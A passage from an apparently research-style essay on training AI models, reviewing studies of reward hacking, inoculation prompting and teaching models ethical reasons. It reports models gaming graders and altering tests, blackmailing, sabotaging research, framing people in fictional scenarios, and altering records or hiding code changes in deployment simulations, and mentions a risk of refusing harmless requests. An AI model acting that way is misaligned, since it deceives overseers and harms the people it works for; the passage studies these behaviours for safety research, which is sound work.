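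This is strong evidence about what reward alone can produce, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the shift towards the grader was smaller and less certain. The early version was less sensitive to the grader, but it had no safety training and nobody had taught it honesty, so we can't tell whether honesty taught early would have lasted as training continued.

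### When training rewards cheating

Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a model earns a high score without doing its task, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded such cheating. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so they seem to have acquired a broader habit of satisfying the grader.

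Cheating can also lead to misconduct that has nothing to do with code. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), cited by Højmark and colleagues, showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that rewarding a model for conduct its developers did not intend can make it misaligned more generally. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that as one version of the company's o3-mini model learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning, its score on a measure of deception involving tools rose. A comparison model's score fell during training.

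MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model that cheating was permitted while it was learning to cheat, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheats and gets the reward, but it no longer disobeys its instructions by doing so, and its conduct elsewhere suffers less. Developers can use the same technique to train a model on insecure code without implying malice.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a simple mathematical account of why such instructions help. If training rewards cheating until the model always cheats, then in simplified form

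increase in cheating without the instruction = k × (100% − cheating that the instruction alone produces)

Here k is the share of what the model learns under the instruction that carries over to prompts without it. Suppose a model cheats on 10 per cent of tasks before training, and ordinary training would raise this to 100 per cent. If an instruction permitting the cheating makes the untrained model cheat on 80 per cent of tasks, training with that instruction can add only 20 points. If k is 0.5, the rate without the instruction then rises by 10 points, to 20 per cent.

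Kutasov and colleagues used the same reasoning in reverse by putting an instruction to be ruthless before highly principled replies. The instruction makes the model's initial conduct worse, so training has to change it more, which led to a larger drop in misconduct.

Giving a model permission to show an unwanted trait during training does not remove the trait. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models rarely showed the trait by default but could still show it when a prompt called for it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, likewise describe the trait as hidden until certain inputs bring it out, and cite work in which the technique gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Anthropic has nevertheless used the technique for high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos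 Preview.

A model trained in this way has learned to cheat when someone wants it to, but has not internalised honesty. This is still much less dangerous than cheating whenever cheating is rewarded. The result is relevant to the analogy because it shows that a sentence of context can change what a model learns from a reward, even when the conduct and the reward stay the same.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

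The most direct comparison of teaching conduct with teaching reasons comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant could achieve its goal unethically but does not. This training in good conduct reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent.

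For the next version, the researchers generated the replies under an additional instruction, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example but was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation. Training on these replies reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

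They also wrote a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant is never tempted and never acts on its own, so the model cannot learn how to act in the tests by copying the assistant.

| Training text | Amount | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
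| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. It also produced a better overall score on a broader automated assessment of misconduct, so its effect extended beyond blackmail and sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the weakness of training close to the tests. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like them, and its rate of blackmail was almost zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

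The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of reasons. The additional instruction could have made the replies more cautious or more deferential as well as more reflective. A cleaner test would be to delete the reasoning from the reflective replies and train another model on what was left.

The quality of the reasoning also seems to matter. As the last step in writing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and revised the reply to fit. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, hardly lower than with no additional training. Even unrevised advice normally includes some explanation, so poor explanations may do very little to reduce misconduct.

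Developers can also teach reasons through documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on discussions of the constitution and on stories that explain why an AI character acts well, and in one comparison this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they did more than memorise it. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. We would say that a person with this gap knew a rule but had not fully adopted it.

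These improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reward in that experiment favoured harmless conduct. The test therefore shows that good conduct can survive more training in the same direction, but not whether it would survive a reward for cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages it. Of the conditions in the behavioural definition, they have good evidence about unfamiliar situations but little about rewards for bad conduct or the absence of observers.

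Even the evidence that teaching reasons helps in unfamiliar situations has limits. In later simulations of everyday deployment, Anthropic found that frontier models altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript. Reasons were also not the only thing that helped, since adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to the safety training slightly improved conduct in new situations, even though the users' requests stayed the same.

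Other researchers have added reasons to ordinary safety data. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) starts from 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones, and has GPT-4o write a rationale for each. For a harmful request, the rationale explains the harm and justifies the refusal. For a harmless one, it explains why the request is safe and how to reach the answer. Including both kinds is sensible, because a model trained only on reasons for refusing might start to find reasons to refuse harmless requests too.

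### Why explanations might work

OpenAI has also put more emphasis on values, at least as a stated aim. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation. The company is also exploring new training methods to help its models learn the core values in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company has promised results in future updates, and Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The statement shows what a second large developer hopes to do, but it is not evidence that teaching reasons works.

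In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the spec still consists of rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character. He also complains that in many of the spec's new examples, several principles would support the same answer, so the examples teach little about hard cases.

Suppose a model's training examples all show an assistant declining to deceive people in stories about a planned shutdown. These examples fit the rules "never deceive people" and "never deceive people in stories about a shutdown" equally well. If the model's inductive bias gives the broad rule a probability of 20 per cent, 1,000 more such examples leave it at 20 per cent. Now suppose each reply includes a reason, such as that the person has a right to know, and that this makes the reply twice as probable under the broad rule as under the narrow one. After ten replies, the odds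 have changed from 4 to 1 against the broad rule to 256 to 1 in favour of it. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, but the calculation shows how a few examples with reasons could teach the broad rule when many examples without them would not.

Hoffman's theory of inductive discipline relies on the child's own sympathy, whereas an explanation can narrow down the rules that fit a network's training data even if the network has no sympathy. The two mechanisms may overlap, since children presumably also use explanations to work out how far a rule extends. But an explanation gives a child who already cares about others a motive to follow the rule, while it may only give a model a clearer idea of what the rule is.

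Persona selection could also explain the same results. A character that gives thoughtful advice about a copyright dispute probably wouldn't blackmail an engineer. On this view, reasons help because they are evidence about the speaker's character. Researchers could test the two explanations by training one model on sound reasons given in a cold, unlikeable voice and another on warm, principled replies without reasons.

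Neither account makes explanations a reliable defence against a model that optimises for its grader's approval. If the grader rewards good explanations, such a model will write them, including the sentence about doing right when nobody is looking. A model following "be honest" and one following "say what scores well" are then equally likely to write the explanation, so it no longer favours the better rule. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training in general may change a model's beliefs about what graders reward without changing its aims. Training on supervised examples and documents is less exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning, because no grader scores the model's own attempts.

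A model can also retain the reasons it was taught but stop acting on them, as the charter model did in Baines and colleagues' imaginary shipping office. Developers who teach reasons should therefore test whether the model acts on them when doing so lowers its reward.

### Whether the reasons have to come early

None of these results depends on teaching reasons early. Kutasov and colleagues started with pretrained models and did not compare this with an earlier start. In inoculation prompting, the permission to cheat also comes late, during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reasons can evidently have a large effect on a model that already has most of its abilities.

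Minder and colleagues found that a model did better on moral dilemmas when their reflections were included throughout pretraining instead of in midtraining. But both models were trained on reflections, and neither was trained on bare examples of good conduct instead. The result suggests that an early start can help a model that learns from reasons, but it doesn't show that reasons need an early start more than examples do. To find out, researchers would have to train two models on conduct alone and two on conduct with reasons, introducing the material early for one model in each pair and late for the other. If an early start reduced misconduct by ten points in both pairs, timing would matter equally with and without reasons.

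Presenting reasons alongside the conduct they explain may matter more than the stage of training at which they appear. In inoculation prompting, the permission to cheat is in the same training example as the cheating. Similarly, Hoffman's parent explains the harm while the other child is still crying over the tower. This favours mixing reasons with examples, which a developer can do at any stage.

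Starting too soon may even have a drawback, if Sam and colleagues are right to suggest that a model needs a stable grasp of language before safety lessons can connect with what it knows. This grasp would probably matter more for reasons than for bare examples, because a learner has to understand an explanation to benefit from it.
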